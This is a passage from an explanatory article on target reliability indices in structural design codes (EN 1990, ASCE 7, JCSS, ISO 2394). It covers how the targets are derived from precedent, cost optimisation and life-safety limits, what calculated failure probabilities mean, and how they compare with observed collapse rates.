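| Both sudden and with widespread damage | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.25 | 4.5 |

The target index of 3.0 for ordinary buildings is the value Ellingwood's team chose in 1980 for dead load combined with live load or snow. According to Structure magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?*, it corresponds to an annual failure probability of 3 in 100,000, or one failure in about 30,000 years. Earthquakes have separate targets because the standard is meant to keep the whole structure from collapsing in a very severe earthquake. ASCE added tables of targets for tsunamis and extraordinary loads in the 2022 edition.

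### An ordinary building under each document

The published target reliability indices for an ordinary office building range from 3.0 to 4.7, but they refer to different periods. The table below converts them to common periods, assuming independent years and a 50-year lifetime.

| Document | Published β | Annual β | Annual failure probability | 50-year β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 1990 (2002), CC2 | 4.7 for 1 year, 3.8 for 50 years | 4.7 | 1 in 770,000 | 3.8 |
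| JCSS and ISO 2394 (2015), normal cost, moderate consequences | 4.2 for 1 year | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 | 3.2 |
| ISO 2394 (1998), moderate cost, moderate consequences | 3.1 for the lifetime | 4.1 | 1 in 52,000 | 3.1 |
| ASCE 7 (2022), category II, failure not sudden or widespread | 3.0 for 50 years | 4.0 | 1 in 33,000 | 3.0 |

EN 1990 permits an annual failure probability that is a tenth of the JCSS value and less than a twentieth of the American one. Köhler could find no documentation of how its target reliability index of 4.7 was derived.

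The target values in EN 1990 and the JCSS table are harder to compare than they look, partly because they apply to different things. EN 1990's values apply to a single member, whereas the JCSS values apply to the whole structural system, or approximately to its dominant member or failure mode. For example, a structure might have ten members, each with an annual β of 4.7, and fail if any one of them fails. If the members fail independently, the structure's failure probability is ten times that of one member, and its β is about 4.2. In a real building the members share the same loads and often the same batch of material, so the gap between member and system β is smaller.

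The other difference comes from the treatment of time. Holický and colleagues suggest that when the long-term load on a floor governs reliability, failures might be independent only if they fall in different blocks of five to ten years, because furniture and equipment stay in place for that long. With ten-year blocks, an annual β of 4.2 converts to 3.8 over 50 years, which is EN 1990's value for an ordinary building, so the two documents agree over 50 years even though their annual targets differ.

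### Adjustments to the targets

**Brittle failure.** ASCE 7 sets higher targets for sudden failures, as the Nordic committee did in 1978. For category II, the target is 4.0 instead of 3.0 if the failure is both sudden and widespread, which makes the permitted failure probability about 40 times lower. JCSS recommends a higher level for members that would collapse without warning but doesn't specify how much higher. EN 1990's table doesn't distinguish sudden failures from others. Vrouwenvelder writes that the degree of warning "plays an unclear role" in present codes.

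The JCSS table assumes that one failure mode dominates. The ten-member example shows why JCSS asks for higher reliability in structures with many equally important ways to fail.

**Existing structures.** Strengthening a finished building costs far more than adding the same strength during design. Holický and colleagues give the example of an existing structure moving from the "moderate" to the "large" cost class. In the JCSS table, this lowers the target for an office building from 4.2 to 3.3 and permits an annual failure probability 36 times as high. They also say that an assessment needs two levels: a minimum, below which the owner should upgrade the structure, and a target for the upgrade. Human safety often determines the minimum, and the upgrade target is close to the one for new structures.

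**Short service lives.** For structures with a life of less than about ten years, JCSS lets designers lower the target by half a class or one class. EN 1990 does not specify what to do when the design life differs from 50 years, and Köhler sees two possibilities. For an ordinary building meant to last ten years, a designer could keep either the annual β at 4.7 or the lifetime β at 3.8. The second option lowers the annual β to 4.3 and permits more than five times the failure probability each year. For a bridge meant to last a century, keeping the lifetime target is the stricter choice.

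**Serviceability and fatigue.** Targets are much lower when failure would not endanger anyone. For irreversible serviceability failures, such as a crack that stays open after the load has gone, JCSS gives annual targets of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.3 for large, normal and small costs of safety. These correspond to failure probabilities of roughly 10%, 5% and 1% a year. EN 1990 gives 2.9 for one year and 1.5 for 50 years, the latter equivalent to a failure probability of about 7%. If every year were independent, the JCSS value of 1.7 would mean a 90% chance of failure within 50 years. Holický and colleagues doubt that serviceability failures are independent from year to year, so the real difference between JCSS and EN 1990 is probably smaller. For reversible failures, such as a floor that vibrates only while people dance on it, ISO 2394 (1998) recommended a β of 0, which means a 50% chance of failure.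 For fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads, EN 1990 gives a range from 1.5 to 3.8 over 50 years, depending on how easily people can inspect and repair the part and how well it tolerates damage.

### From consequence class to design

In EN 1990 (2002), a building's consequence class can change its design through K_FI, a multiplier on the partial factors for loads. K_FI is 0.9 for CC1, 1.0 for CC2 and 1.1 for CC3, and it applies only to loads that make failure more likely. The usual factor of 1.5 on wind becomes 1.35 for a greenhouse (CC1) and 1.65 for a grandstand (CC3).

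If the mean and standard deviation of the hanging rod's strength both change in proportion to the multiplier, the rod's β over 50 years is 3.1 with a multiplier of 0.9, 3.8 with 1.0 and 4.4 with 1.1. These values are slightly further apart than the official targets of 3.3, 3.8 and 4.3.

The multiplier has less effect when the load varies more. Köhler tested it on generic steel, concrete and timber members with a variable load whose yearly maximum had a coefficient of variation of 0.40. The three classes' reliability indices were closer together than their targets. Within a single class, β also varied with the ratio of permanent to variable load, by about as much as the targets differ between CC1 and CC3. The mix of loads on a building can therefore affect its reliability as much as its consequence class does.

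American practice also uses multipliers, called importance factors. For earthquakes, Showalter and Hyde list 1.00 for risk categories I and II, 1.25 for III and 1.50 for IV. For snow, the 2022 edition of ASCE 7 replaced these factors with a separate map for each risk category. Researchers analysed nearly 8,000 measurement sites and calculated the snow load at each site that would give a typical steel roof member the target β. Structure magazine reports that the ratio between the loads for different categories varies with the local climate, so no single multiplier could have produced these loads everywhere.

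For CC3, however, EN 1990 (2002) normally prefers stricter checking to a higher multiplier. BSI sets out three levels:

| Class | Who checks the design | Who inspects the construction |
|---|---|---|
| CC1 | The person who prepared it | The builders themselves |
| CC2 | Someone else, following the organisation's procedures | Inspectors following the organisation's procedures |
| CC3 | A different organisation | A third party |

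These measures are meant to catch gross errors, such as a misplaced decimal point or missing reinforcement, which a 10% increase in the design load would often not cover. They can also be stricter than the structure's class requires. For example, a lighting pole might be put in the lowest class to save money but still get stricter supervision and inspection. A country may also reduce the partial factor on a material if inspection is better than the structure's class requires. According to the standard, this reduction offsets the lower uncertainty, so the reliability level stays the same.

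The second-generation edition covers the quality of design and construction work as well as checking and inspection. Like the target indices, this guidance is informative, and Formichi notes that its use depends on each country's legal system.

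## How were the target numbers chosen?

Code committees can justify a target in three ways. They can match the reliability of structures people already accept, choose the reliability that costs society least, or limit the risk to human life. *Current Safety Acceptance Criteria in Codes and Standards* (2008), a conference review, distinguishes the same three approaches. In practice, committees combine them. Vrouwenvelder adds environmental damage, and appears to say that the central target value came from earlier codes and that the other considerations account for the differences between classes of structure.

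### Copying accepted practice

The American targets of 1980 were set to match the reliability of existing designs, and EN 1990 also relies on precedent. According to Köhler, one of its annexes gives long experience with a building tradition as the leading principle behind its partial factors.

The case for precedent is that people have lived and worked in existing buildings for generations and seem content with the risk. Köhler points out that this assumes existing practice is optimal on average. He finds the assumption strong but reasonable, because safety requirements have not been strict enough to prevent necessary construction, and society appears to accept the remaining danger to life.

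Precedent also has a technical advantage, because every calculated β depends on assumptions about how loads and strengths vary. If analysts overestimate the scatter of wind loads, the calculated β falls for old and new designs alike, and a comparison between them still holds. Many design formulas also contain what Köhler calls "hidden safety", cautious assumptions that engineers built in over decades in place of an explicit allowance for uncertainty. If a formula underestimates the strength of every beam by 15%, a committee that matches old practice keeps this margin without knowing its size, whereas a committee that aims for an absolute β of 4.2 must know the size or its beams will be stronger than it intended. But a committee that only compares new designs with old ones never learns how safe the structures are in absolute terms.

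Experience is also lopsided evidence, because a collapse leads to an inquiry and often a stricter code, but nobody investigates a beam twice as strong as it needs to be. Precedent therefore tends to preserve wasteful designs. Inspected brick walls and steel floor beams were both accepted practice in the United States in the 1970s, although their calculated failure probabilities differed by a factor of about 100 billion.

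Relying on precedent can also preserve past errors, especially about rare loads. If a severe earthquake strikes a town once in 500 years on average, the town has a 90% chance of going 50 years without one, so 50 years without damage is weak evidence that its buildings could survive such an earthquake. New materials and structural forms have no precedent to follow.

The origin of EN 1990's annual target reliability index of 4.7 for ordinary buildings is undocumented. Köhler finds the target high compared with earlier codes, so precedent does not explain it. Attempts to derive a target from cost or life safety have also produced different values.

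### Minimising total cost

Extra strength costs money at the start, and a failure would cost money later. Rosenblueth and Mendoza proposed in 1971 that engineers choose the design with the lowest total cost, and Hasofer and Rackwitz later developed the method. Streicher and Rackwitz (2002), in *Structural optimization*, express the aim as the benefit of the structure minus its construction cost and the expected cost of damage, with future sums discounted to the present. An office is about as useful with a β of 3.8 as with 4.2, so the choice between them depends only on the two costs.

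Streicher and Rackwitz distinguish owners who abandon a structure after it fails from owners who rebuild it. Code writers assume rebuilding. Bushinskaya and Timashev (2023) explain in *Reliability Based Design of Civil and Industrial Engineering Structures* that a code governs a long series of structures, because a new building under similar rules will replace each one that fails or becomes obsolete.

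A simplified version of the calculation needs four quantities:

- Φ(−β), the failure probability in any one year
- c, the construction cost of raising β by one
- H, the total cost of a failure, including rebuilding
- r, the annual interest rate

At an interest rate of 3%, an income of $3 a year for ever is worth $100 today. In the same way, an expected loss of HΦ(−β) every year has a present value of HΦ(−β)/r. With C₀ for the part of the construction cost that doesn't depend on β, the total is:

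C(β) = C₀ + cβ + HΦ(−β) / r

At the minimum, a slight increase in β costs exactly as much as it saves. The slope of Φ(−β) is −φ(β), where φ is the height of the bell curve, so the condition is:

φ(β) = c r / H

Suppose an office building costs $10 million, each unit of β adds 1% ($100,000), a failure costs 300% ($30 million), and the interest rate is 3%. These inputs are only illustrative. They give φ(β) = 0.0001 and an optimal annual β of 4.07, which is a failure probability of about 1 in 43,000 a year. The costs around the optimum are:

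| Annual β | Extra construction cost, compared with β = 3.1 | Present value of expected failures | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0 | $968,000 | $968,000 |
| 3.6 | $50,000 | $159,000 | $209,000 |
| 4.1 | $100,000 | $21,000 | $121,000 |
| 4.6 | $150,000 | $2,000 | $152,000 |
| 5.1 | $200,000 | $200 | $200,000 |

Setting the target too low costs society more than setting it too high by the same amount. A β of 3.6 costs $88,000 more than a β of 4.1, while a β of 4.6 costs only $31,000 more. A committee that is unsure of its inputs therefore has a reason to choose a target on the high side.

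The optimal β rises from about 4.1 to 4.6 if a failure costs ten times as much, and falls to about 3.5 if safety does. Doubling or halving the failure cost moves β by only 0.17, so rough estimates are enough to find it approximately. But this stability comes partly from the β scale, since doubling the failure cost nearly halves the optimal failure probability.

Holický and colleagues trace the JCSS table of targets to a fuller calculation in Rackwitz's *Optimization* (2000). The illustrative building belongs in that table's "moderate consequences" column, where the target at normal cost is 4.2. The close match is partly luck, since a different value of c would have changed the result.

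In the fuller calculation, the designer chooses the ratio of mean strength to mean load, and the cost is for extra strength rather than extra β. Köhler also allows for demolition by adding an obsolescence rate to the interest rate. The obsolescence rate is 2% a year for a building that lasts 50 years on average. Each replacement building requires new spending on safety, so safety is a poorer investment when buildings have short lives. In the illustration, adding this 2% to the 3% interest rate lowers the optimal β from 4.07 to 3.94.

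Köhler points out that the optimum depends only on how much the failure probability changes when the structure is made stronger. Suppose one building in 10,000 fails because someone left out the reinforcement, and a slightly thicker column would not have saved it. Such failures add the same amount to the expected cost of every design, so the optimal strength does not change. Analysts can therefore leave gross human error out of the optimisation, even though it strongly affects the true failure probability.

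The cost of failure is the hardest input to estimate. Köhler describes how analysts can work backwards, assuming that existing codes are optimal on average and calculating the failure cost that would make them so. A target calculated from that cost therefore depends on past practice. *Life safety in the Reliability-Based design and assessment of structures* (Pandey, Viljoen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 50 years of work, finds that calibration to existing practice and cost minimisation lead to comparable levels of safety. This agreement supports both methods only to the extent that the cost studies did not take their failure costs from the codes.

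A target for a whole class of structures is also a compromise between the cases it covers. De Koker and Elvin (2018), in *Risk-based member reliability in structural design*, modelled the best reliability for a single structural member and found that they had to consider its cost, the liability for its failure and its location in the structure. Way, de Koker and Viljoen (2022), in *Effect of Decision Parameter Efficiency on Target Reliability*, investigated why generic cost calculations for serviceability had given different targets from calculations for specific cases.

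### Why large uncertainty lowers the target

The advice from JCSS to lower the target for a very uncertain load may seem backwards, but it follows from the cost condition.

If load and strength both follow lognormal distributions, raising β by one means multiplying the mean strength by a fixed factor, which is larger when load and strength vary more. The member has to be 12% stronger when both have a coefficient of variation of 0.08, and 78% stronger when the coefficients are 0.60 for the load and 0.15 for the strength. If c increases in the same proportion, from 1% to 6.5% of the construction cost, the optimal β of the illustrative building falls from 4.07 to 3.58, and its failure probability becomes about seven times as high. This understates the effect, because a member under an erratic load must already be much stronger to reach any given β, so the 78% increase applies to a larger starting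 strength.

The building with the erratic load has a lower target but is still much stronger than the other one. The high cost of resisting an erratic load may also explain why structures should be less safe against earthquakes than against gravity loads, a question Ellingwood's team left open.

The rule makes most sense for scatter that nobody can reduce cheaply. If engineers are uncertain about a load only because they have not measured it, measuring it may cost less than adding steel. JCSS recognises a similar trade-off for quality assurance and inspection. They add to the cost of safety, which supports a lower target, but they also reduce uncertainty, which supports a higher one. JCSS gives no general rule for weighing the two effects.

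The rule also gives the least protection to occupants who live with the most erratic hazards, and a calculation of total cost does not correct this.

### Limits on the risk to life

The most direct way to protect people is to limit each person's chance of being killed. Vrouwenvelder gives the form of such a limit:

P_f × P(d|f) < factor × 10⁻⁵ per year

Here P(d|f) is the probability that a person dies if the structure fails. If it is 10% and the factor is 1, the annual failure probability must stay below 1 in 10,000, which means a β of at least 3.7. If failure is certain to kill the person, β must be at least 4.3. The factor depends on the cost of safety and on whether people take the risk voluntarily, and committees use other accepted risks as a guide. Vrouwenvelder lists annual probabilities of death of about 1 in 9,000 from accidents in the home, 1 in 13,000 from car travel and 1 in 70,000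 from air travel. Under a limit of 1 in 100,000, structural failure adds little to these risks. Vrouwenvelder cautions that P(d|f) is hard to assess and that the limit doesn't cover injuries.

A limit on individual risk does not depend on how many people share the danger. A cottage with two occupants and a grandstand with 5,000 spectators can both satisfy it, so some authorities also limit the probability of accidents according to the number of deaths. If the permitted probability falls with the square of that number, an accident that kills 100 people must be 100 times less probable than one that kills 10, though it kills only ten times as many. The additional factor of ten reflects public aversion to disasters. Vrouwenvelder judges that codes focus on the total number of deaths in a collapse, and that the individual limits in various countries may sometimes be stricter.

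Neither kind of limit explains why the number should be 10⁻⁵ and not 10⁻⁴. Engineers have tried to answer this with the life quality index, a measure of how well off a society is in both income and length of life. Bushinskaya and Timashev give the formula:

L = G^q × e

G is gross domestic product (GDP) per person, e is life expectancy at birth, and q represents the trade-off between income and time to live. The value of q comes from the amount of time that people give up to earn a living:

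q = w / (s(1 − w))

In this formula, w is the share of all time that the population spends at work, and s is the ratio of personal income to GDP. If half the population works 40 hours a week, w is about 0.12. With an s of 0.6, q is about 0.23. At this q, a society that gives up about 4.4% of its income for a 1% gain in life expectancy keeps the same index. A safety measure raises the index if it costs less than this for the same gain, and lowers it if it costs more.

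The index leads to an amount that a society can afford to spend to prevent one death, which engineers call the societal willingness to pay. Köhler reproduces values from ISO 2394, which use GDP figures for 2008 and adjust for differences in prices between countries. At an interest rate of 3%, they are:

| Country | Willingness to pay to prevent one death |
|---|---|
| Australia | $4.3 million |
| Norway | $3.5 million |
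| United States | $2.8 million |
| Brazil | $712,000 |
| Mali | $48,000 |

These amounts depend on the interest rate used to discount future years of life. The American figure is $3.2 million at 2% and $2.5 million at 4%. People in industrialised countries have an average of about 40 years left to live, and Bushinskaya and Timashev show that discounting at typical rates of 3 to 4% reduces this to about 20.

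### How ISO 2394 combines cost and life safety

The JCSS table came from cost optimisation alone, so it does not guarantee an acceptable risk to life, as Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design*. Their solution, which ISO adopted in the 2015 edition of ISO 2394, keeps the cost-based targets and adds a minimum reliability.

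The minimum follows from a simple principle: designers should continue to add safety as long as it saves lives for less than society's willingness to pay. ISO uses this ratio to apply it:

K₁ = C₁(r + ω) / (SWTP × N)

C₁ is the cost of increasing the mean strength by an amount equal to the mean load, ω is the obsolescence rate, SWTP is the societal willingness to pay, and N is the expected number of deaths if the structure fails. The top of the fraction is the yearly cost of extra safety, and the bottom is the value of the lives at stake. Holický and colleagues list the resulting minimums from the final draft of the standard:

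| Relative cost of saving lives | K₁ | Minimum annual β |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.001 to 0.01 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 3.7 |
| Small | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 4.2 |

If C₁ is $100,000 for an American office building, and interest and obsolescence total 5% a year, the extra safety costs $5,000 a year. If a failure would kill five people, the lives at stake are worth about $14 million on this scale, K₁ is 0.00035, and the minimum β is 3.7. If it would kill 50 people, K₁ is 0.000035 and the minimum β is 4.2.

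N is the number of deaths expected if the structure fails, which can differ from the number of people who would die in a collapse on an average day. Köhler gives the example of a stadium grandstand, which is most likely to collapse when it is full because the spectators are the load.

The cost-based target governs in most cases. The minimums match the JCSS targets for minor consequences, so a structure with moderate or large consequences has a cost-based target above its minimum if its relative cost is the same in both tables. But K₁ also depends on the number of people, so the relative costs can differ. For example, an old theatre that is expensive to strengthen has a cost-based target of 3.7. If a collapse would kill hundreds of people, its K₁ may be small enough to require a minimum of 4.2, in which case the life-safety minimum governs.

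Köhler's equations imply that, if society's interest rate applies throughout, the cost-based target governs as long as the total cost of a failure is greater than the willingness to pay multiplied by the expected deaths. For the illustrative $10 million building, where a failure costs $30 million, the life-safety criterion governs from 11 expected deaths.

More recent papers disagree about how far to separate the two criteria. Liu, Yang and Frangopol (2021), in *Determining Target Reliability Index of Structures Based on Cost Optimization*, object that the result of a cost optimisation depends on the price it puts on deaths, which can lead to too much or too little spending on safety. They calculate a cost-optimal β without counting deaths, find an acceptable β separately from limits on the risk to life, and take the higher β as the target. This method still relies on a price for life if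 the acceptable β comes from society's willingness to pay. The 2025 review by Pandey, Viljoen and colleagues instead describes a cost calculation that includes deaths and injuries, with life-safety minimums as an additional protection.

Pandey, van Coile and Nathwani (2023), in *Life Quality Index for Optimizing a Safety Improvement Program*, go further and optimise the life quality index. They show that cost minimisation without life safety is a special case of this problem, and that including life safety raises the target.

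The life quality index may set a higher reliability target than cost alone would, but *Target reliabilities for key members in building structures* (2025) warns that it can still permit a greater risk to life than current designs do. For key members, whose failure could kill many people, the paper therefore recommends annual targets based on precedent, matching the risks implicit in current Eurocode practice.

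### Objections

Many people object to putting a price on human life. JCSS describes the best level of reliability as more controversial when the expected losses include lives. Köhler replies that the willingness to pay comes from small changes in the probability of death across a population and is not the value of any person's life, which money cannot express. Köhler prefers to call it what a society is able to pay. JCSS's *Workshop on Risk Acceptance Criteria in Civil Engineering Decision Making* started from the related point that safety takes shared resources that have other uses. Engineers can also make the comparison in time instead of money. A measure that truly saves lives should add more years of healthy life than the years of work needed to fund it.

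These replies are a convincing defence of setting some limit on spending, since a committee that refuses to name an amount still implies one through its safety factors. They are less convincing about differences between countries, such as an American willingness to pay that is 59 times Mali's. Mali's government has a good reason to use the lower figure, because spending more on columns may leave it less for clinics. That reason doesn't apply to a foreign company that builds a factory there and could afford to spend more.

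The owner of a building may also save money while other people bear the risk. Suppose the owner of the illustrative office building would pay only a sixth of the cost of a failure, and discounts future losses at 10% because its capital is expensive. The owner's optimal β is then 3.25 instead of 4.07. Building to the lower β saves the owner about $80,000 on construction, but it makes failure about 24 times as likely and raises society's expected losses by almost $550,000.

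Köhler wants codes to reflect society's preferences. Köhler would let private owners use their own interest rate to find the design they prefer, but would require everyone to use society's rate, roughly 2 to 5%, to check that the risk to life is acceptable. In the course slides *Target Reliability II*, Köhler adds that society's preferences about life safety cannot depend on how much a business venture might profit.

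Even so, a calculation for society as a whole adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. A neighbour who gains nothing from a tower can still be in danger from it. A limit based on willingness to pay does not fully protect that neighbour, because it permits a high risk wherever safety is expensive enough. An individual risk limit does protect them fully, if the authority keeps its factor fixed.

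Discounting also shifts risk by favouring present builders over future occupants. At 3% a year, a loss in 50 years counts for only 23% of the same loss today. Köhler defends discounting on the grounds that society's rate reflects the needs of future generations and is typically lower than a private rate.

Targets can also be criticised for ignoring the cost of safety, as those in EN 1990 do. In the illustration, a tenfold difference in this cost moves the optimal β by 0.6, more than the step of 0.5 between EN 1990's consequence classes. A uniform target has some merit, because a tenant is in the same danger whether strengthening the building is cheap or expensive, and an authority can check a building's use more easily than its costs. But it can make the owner of an old building spend a lot for a small gain, or leave cheap protection out of a new one. Steenbergen, Rózsás and Vrouwenvelder,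 in *Target reliability of new and existing structures*, propose annual targets that account for the cost of extra reliability, the consequences of failure and the uncertainty in loads and strengths. The 2008 review also describes a "discount" for existing structures as unavoidable, for legal and economic reasons, and recommends that committees review their criteria periodically.

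## What does the calculated probability mean, and what does it leave out?

A target reliability index of 3.8 limits the calculated failure probability, which depends on the probability distributions engineers assume. Two engineers can agree on the average and scatter of a structure's load and still, by assuming different distributions, calculate failure probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 20.

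### One rod, three failure probabilities

The hanging rod's β of 3.8 came from assuming a normal distribution for the largest load in 50 years, which averages 38 kN and has a coefficient of variation of 0.21. The table keeps the load's mean and standard deviation and changes only the type of distribution:

| Distribution of the load | Level the load has a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding | Level it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding | Failure probability | β |
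|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 48.3 kN | 67.8 kN | 1 in 14,000 | 3.8 |
| Lognormal | 48.6 kN | 80.7 kN | 1 in 1,300 | 3.2 |
| Gumbel | 48.4 kN | 91.8 kN | 1 in 500 | 2.9 |

Failure is ten times as probable with a lognormal load as with a normal one, and 28 times as probable with a Gumbel load. The rod meets EN 1990's target for an office if the load is normal, but misses even the lower target for a greenhouse if the load is Gumbel. To reach a β of 3.8 under the Gumbel load, it would need an average strength of about 97 kN, which is 27% more than its current 76 kN.

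The three distributions nearly coincide at loads that engineers might observe, differing by only 0.3 kN at the 1 in 10 level. They diverge in the upper tail, where there are almost no measurements but where the loads cause most of the failures. It takes 50 years to observe a single 50-year maximum, so engineers usually extrapolate from yearly maxima.

JCSS's *Annex D*, the part of the Probabilistic Model Code on the meaning of probability, treats choosing the type of distribution as a different problem from not knowing the mean or the standard deviation. More data quickly improve an estimate of the mean, but settling the type of distribution would take an unrealistic amount of data, all collected while conditions stayed the same. Because the result can be very sensitive to the type chosen, JCSS concludes that engineers need standard inputs for this choice.

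A target reliability index has no fixed meaning without the assumptions used to calculate it. One code could prescribe normal loads and a target of 3.8, and another Gumbel loads and a target of about 2.9. Both would produce the same rod, although the second would appear to allow 28 times as many failures.

### Standard inputs

The Probabilistic Model Code supplies such inputs. As JCSS (2023) lists them, its chapters fall into three parts:

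- **Basis of design** covers the principles, including limit states, uncertainty, reliability and the target table.
- **Load models** cover self-weight, live load, car parks, snow, wind, temperature, waves, earthquakes, impact and fire.
- **Resistance models** cover concrete, three kinds of steel, timber, soil and masonry, as well as dimensions, fatigue and the errors of engineering formulas.

The code uses a normal distribution for self-weight and a lognormal distribution, with a coefficient of variation of 0.07, for the yield strength of rolled structural steel. The model for the live load on a floor adds two random processes. One represents furniture and equipment, and stays constant until it jumps to a new level at a random moment, for instance when a new tenant moves in. The other represents short spikes in load from events such as a crowded party.

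The code treats model uncertainty as another random variable, which multiplies a formula's prediction. For the shear strength of a concrete beam, this multiplier has a mean of 1.4 and a coefficient of variation of 0.25. If the formula predicts 100 kN, the real strength averages 140 kN, with a standard deviation of 35 kN. The extra 40% is an example of the hidden safety that Köhler describes. For a steel beam in bending, the mean is 1.0 and the coefficient of variation is only 0.05, because the theory is better.

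Leaving model uncertainty out makes a structure look safer than it is. Suppose the calculated load on the hanging rod is right on average but has a model error with a coefficient of variation of 0.10. Including that error lowers the rod's β from 3.8 to about 3.5 and nearly triples its failure probability.

Standard inputs can still be wrong. *A review of stochastic live load models for code calibration* (2023) compared the published models with the design loads in the Eurocodes and ASCE 7, and found the JCSS parameters for live load often too conservative and unrealistic. If the assumed live loads are too high, the calculated β for every office is too low. JCSS also concedes that the code mostly uses one type of distribution for each variable and ignores the possibility that another type is correct.

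In the preface to its Probabilistic Model Code, JCSS calls the code "a first attempt" and expects to adapt and extend it several times. A permanent JCSS working party is responsible for this, and *The JCSS probabilistic model Code, future developments* (*Structural Safety*, 2024) discusses the plans. The Eurocode committees have gathered their own models, and an annex to JRC's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024) lists distributions for loads, materials and model uncertainties that reflect the committees' current views. A reported β therefore means little unless the engineer also names the models used to calculate it.

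### Frequency, formality or belief

Even with agreed inputs, engineers disagree about what the resulting number describes. JCSS discusses three interpretations.

The frequency interpretation treats the failure probability as a forecast of how many structures will fail. The JCSS target for an ordinary office building is an annual β of 4.2, which is a failure probability of about 1.3 in 100,000 per year. Under this interpretation, if 100,000 such buildings stand for ten years, about 13 should fail. JCSS rejects this interpretation for structural design because it requires plentiful data and a world that does not change. It accepts a conditional version, in which the structure has this failure probability if the models are right.

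Under the formal interpretation, β and its target have no meaning outside the design procedure. Engineers calculate β by fixed rules and compare it with a target that reproduces the average result of earlier codes. The two codes for the hanging rod are then fully equivalent, despite their different distributions and targets. This avoids arguments about data but makes the probability useless for other purposes. The cost calculations behind the JCSS targets multiply the failure probability by the cost of a failure, which makes sense only if the probability has some connection with actual failures. An engineer who updates an estimate after testing a beam also needs the original estimate to be meaningful.

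JCSS adopts the Bayesian interpretation, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief, given what people know, and is used to support decisions. The probability doesn't predict the failure rate of any particular group of structures. JCSS claims only that careful analyses will be right on average over many decisions, with individual estimates sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The code's distributions represent the judgement of a large group of experts where data are scarce. Engineers use Bayes' theorem to update these distributions with any available data, and with enough data the result approaches an observed frequency.

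The calculated probabilities can be right on average only if the experts, as a group, are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. JCSS suggests that calibration to common practice can ensure this, but that is doubtful. A bias that affects old and new designs alike does not show up in calibration and can be found only by comparing the calculated probabilities with real failures.

Some engineers conclude that data are too scarce for probabilities and that codes should return to traditional safety factors. JCSS replies that engineers have no more data for choosing a safety factor than for choosing a distribution. Both choices require judgement, and the probabilistic method at least makes it explicit. This is a good argument for using probabilities to compare designs, but it doesn't show that the absolute numbers are accurate.

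Engineers have used calculated failure probabilities for more than 50 years, but what they mean is still an open question, according to Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025) in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*. They observe that engineers often call these probabilities "nominal" or "notional" to stress that the values depend on a model and on the available observations.

### What the targets exclude

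The JCSS targets apply to structures as designed, not as built. If a drawing shows eight reinforcing bars in a column and the builder installs six, the calculated β still refers to the column with eight. JCSS also excludes failures caused by human error or ignorance, and failures with non-structural causes.

Its safety requirement has two parts. The first is a set of assumptions about the quality management, including supervision of design and construction, that is meant to avoid gross errors. The second is the target, which is conditional on those assumptions. A β of 4.2 thus means that the annual failure probability is 1 in 75,000 if nobody makes a serious mistake.

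This condition limits what a stricter target can achieve. Suppose one office building in 10,000 collapses within 50 years because of a gross error, and the others have a β of 3.8 over the same period. The total failure probability is about 17 in 100,000, of which the target covers 7. Raising β to 4.3 cuts the covered part by a factor of more than eight, but the total drops only to about 11 in 100,000. Halving the number of gross errors instead would lower the total to about 12 in 100,000.

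Engineers leave human error out partly because they can't calculate it reliably. Three of the calculations collected in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings* (Proske and Schmid, 2022) concerned human failure, and their results ranged from 6 in a million to 9 in 100. If a committee added such a number to its target, that number would far outweigh everything else. Vrouwenvelder wrote in 2014 that methods for analysing human reliability were progressing, but that a meaningful link with structural reliability analysis was still far away.

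### Why structures actually fail

*Errors in Structural Engineering*, a 1988 literature review, attributes most structural failures to human errors in design, construction or operation. *Human Factors in Civil and Geotechnical Engineering Failures* (1993) evaluated about 500 failures, mostly from its writer's own unpublished investigations. Of these, 58% originated in design, 38% in construction and 4% in operation. About half of the problems that appeared during construction also stemmed from the design.

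These percentages come from one engineer's investigations, which clients commission when they suspect that someone is at fault. Looking at counts of collapses instead, Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, attributes the vast majority to natural hazards: earthquakes for buildings, and floods and river erosion for bridges. The German flood of July 2021 alone destroyed at least 62 bridges. Proske adds that poor design and poor quality control now play a minor role in industrialised countries, compared with earlier times and with developing countries.

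The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The 500 cases included several kinds of failure, and many failures, such as a cracked wall or a sinking foundation, never lead to collapse. The categories also overlap. If a river washes away the ground under a bridge pier, a collapse database lists the cause as a flood, while an investigator may find that the designer should have made the foundation deeper.

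The causes of collapse also change over time. A lack of engineering knowledge caused more than half of bridge collapses before 1900 and causes almost none today, while the share caused by natural hazards rose from 5% to 30%. New technology can again lead to collapses from a lack of knowledge. French engineers built more than 200 cable bridges within a few years after 1830, until the Basse-Chaîne bridge collapsed in 1850 and killed over 200 people. Several steel box-girder bridges collapsed around 1970, after a similar wave of enthusiasm. In both periods, engineers lacked the long experience they needed to check their methods.

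### Calculated and observed failure rates

An observed collapse rate is the number of structures that collapse in a year divided by the number that exist. Other industries commonly compare observed rates with calculated probabilities, but Proske and Schmid note that the construction industry often rejects the comparison.

Calculated failure probabilities for buildings in 21 publications ranged from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹ a year. The median, leaving out earthquakes and other accidental loads, was 1.06 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 94,000. The actual rate of building collapses worldwide, leaving out earthquakes and floods, was 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 300,000, which is about a third of the calculated median.

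Proske later published similar figures for other structures. All rates are for one year:

| Structure | Median calculated failure probability | Median observed collapse rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 1.06 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 |
| Tunnels | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.15 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 |
| Bridges | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.17 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 |
| Retaining walls | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 8.14 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 |
| Wind turbines | 1.23 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 |
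| Dams | 3.46 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.02 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 |
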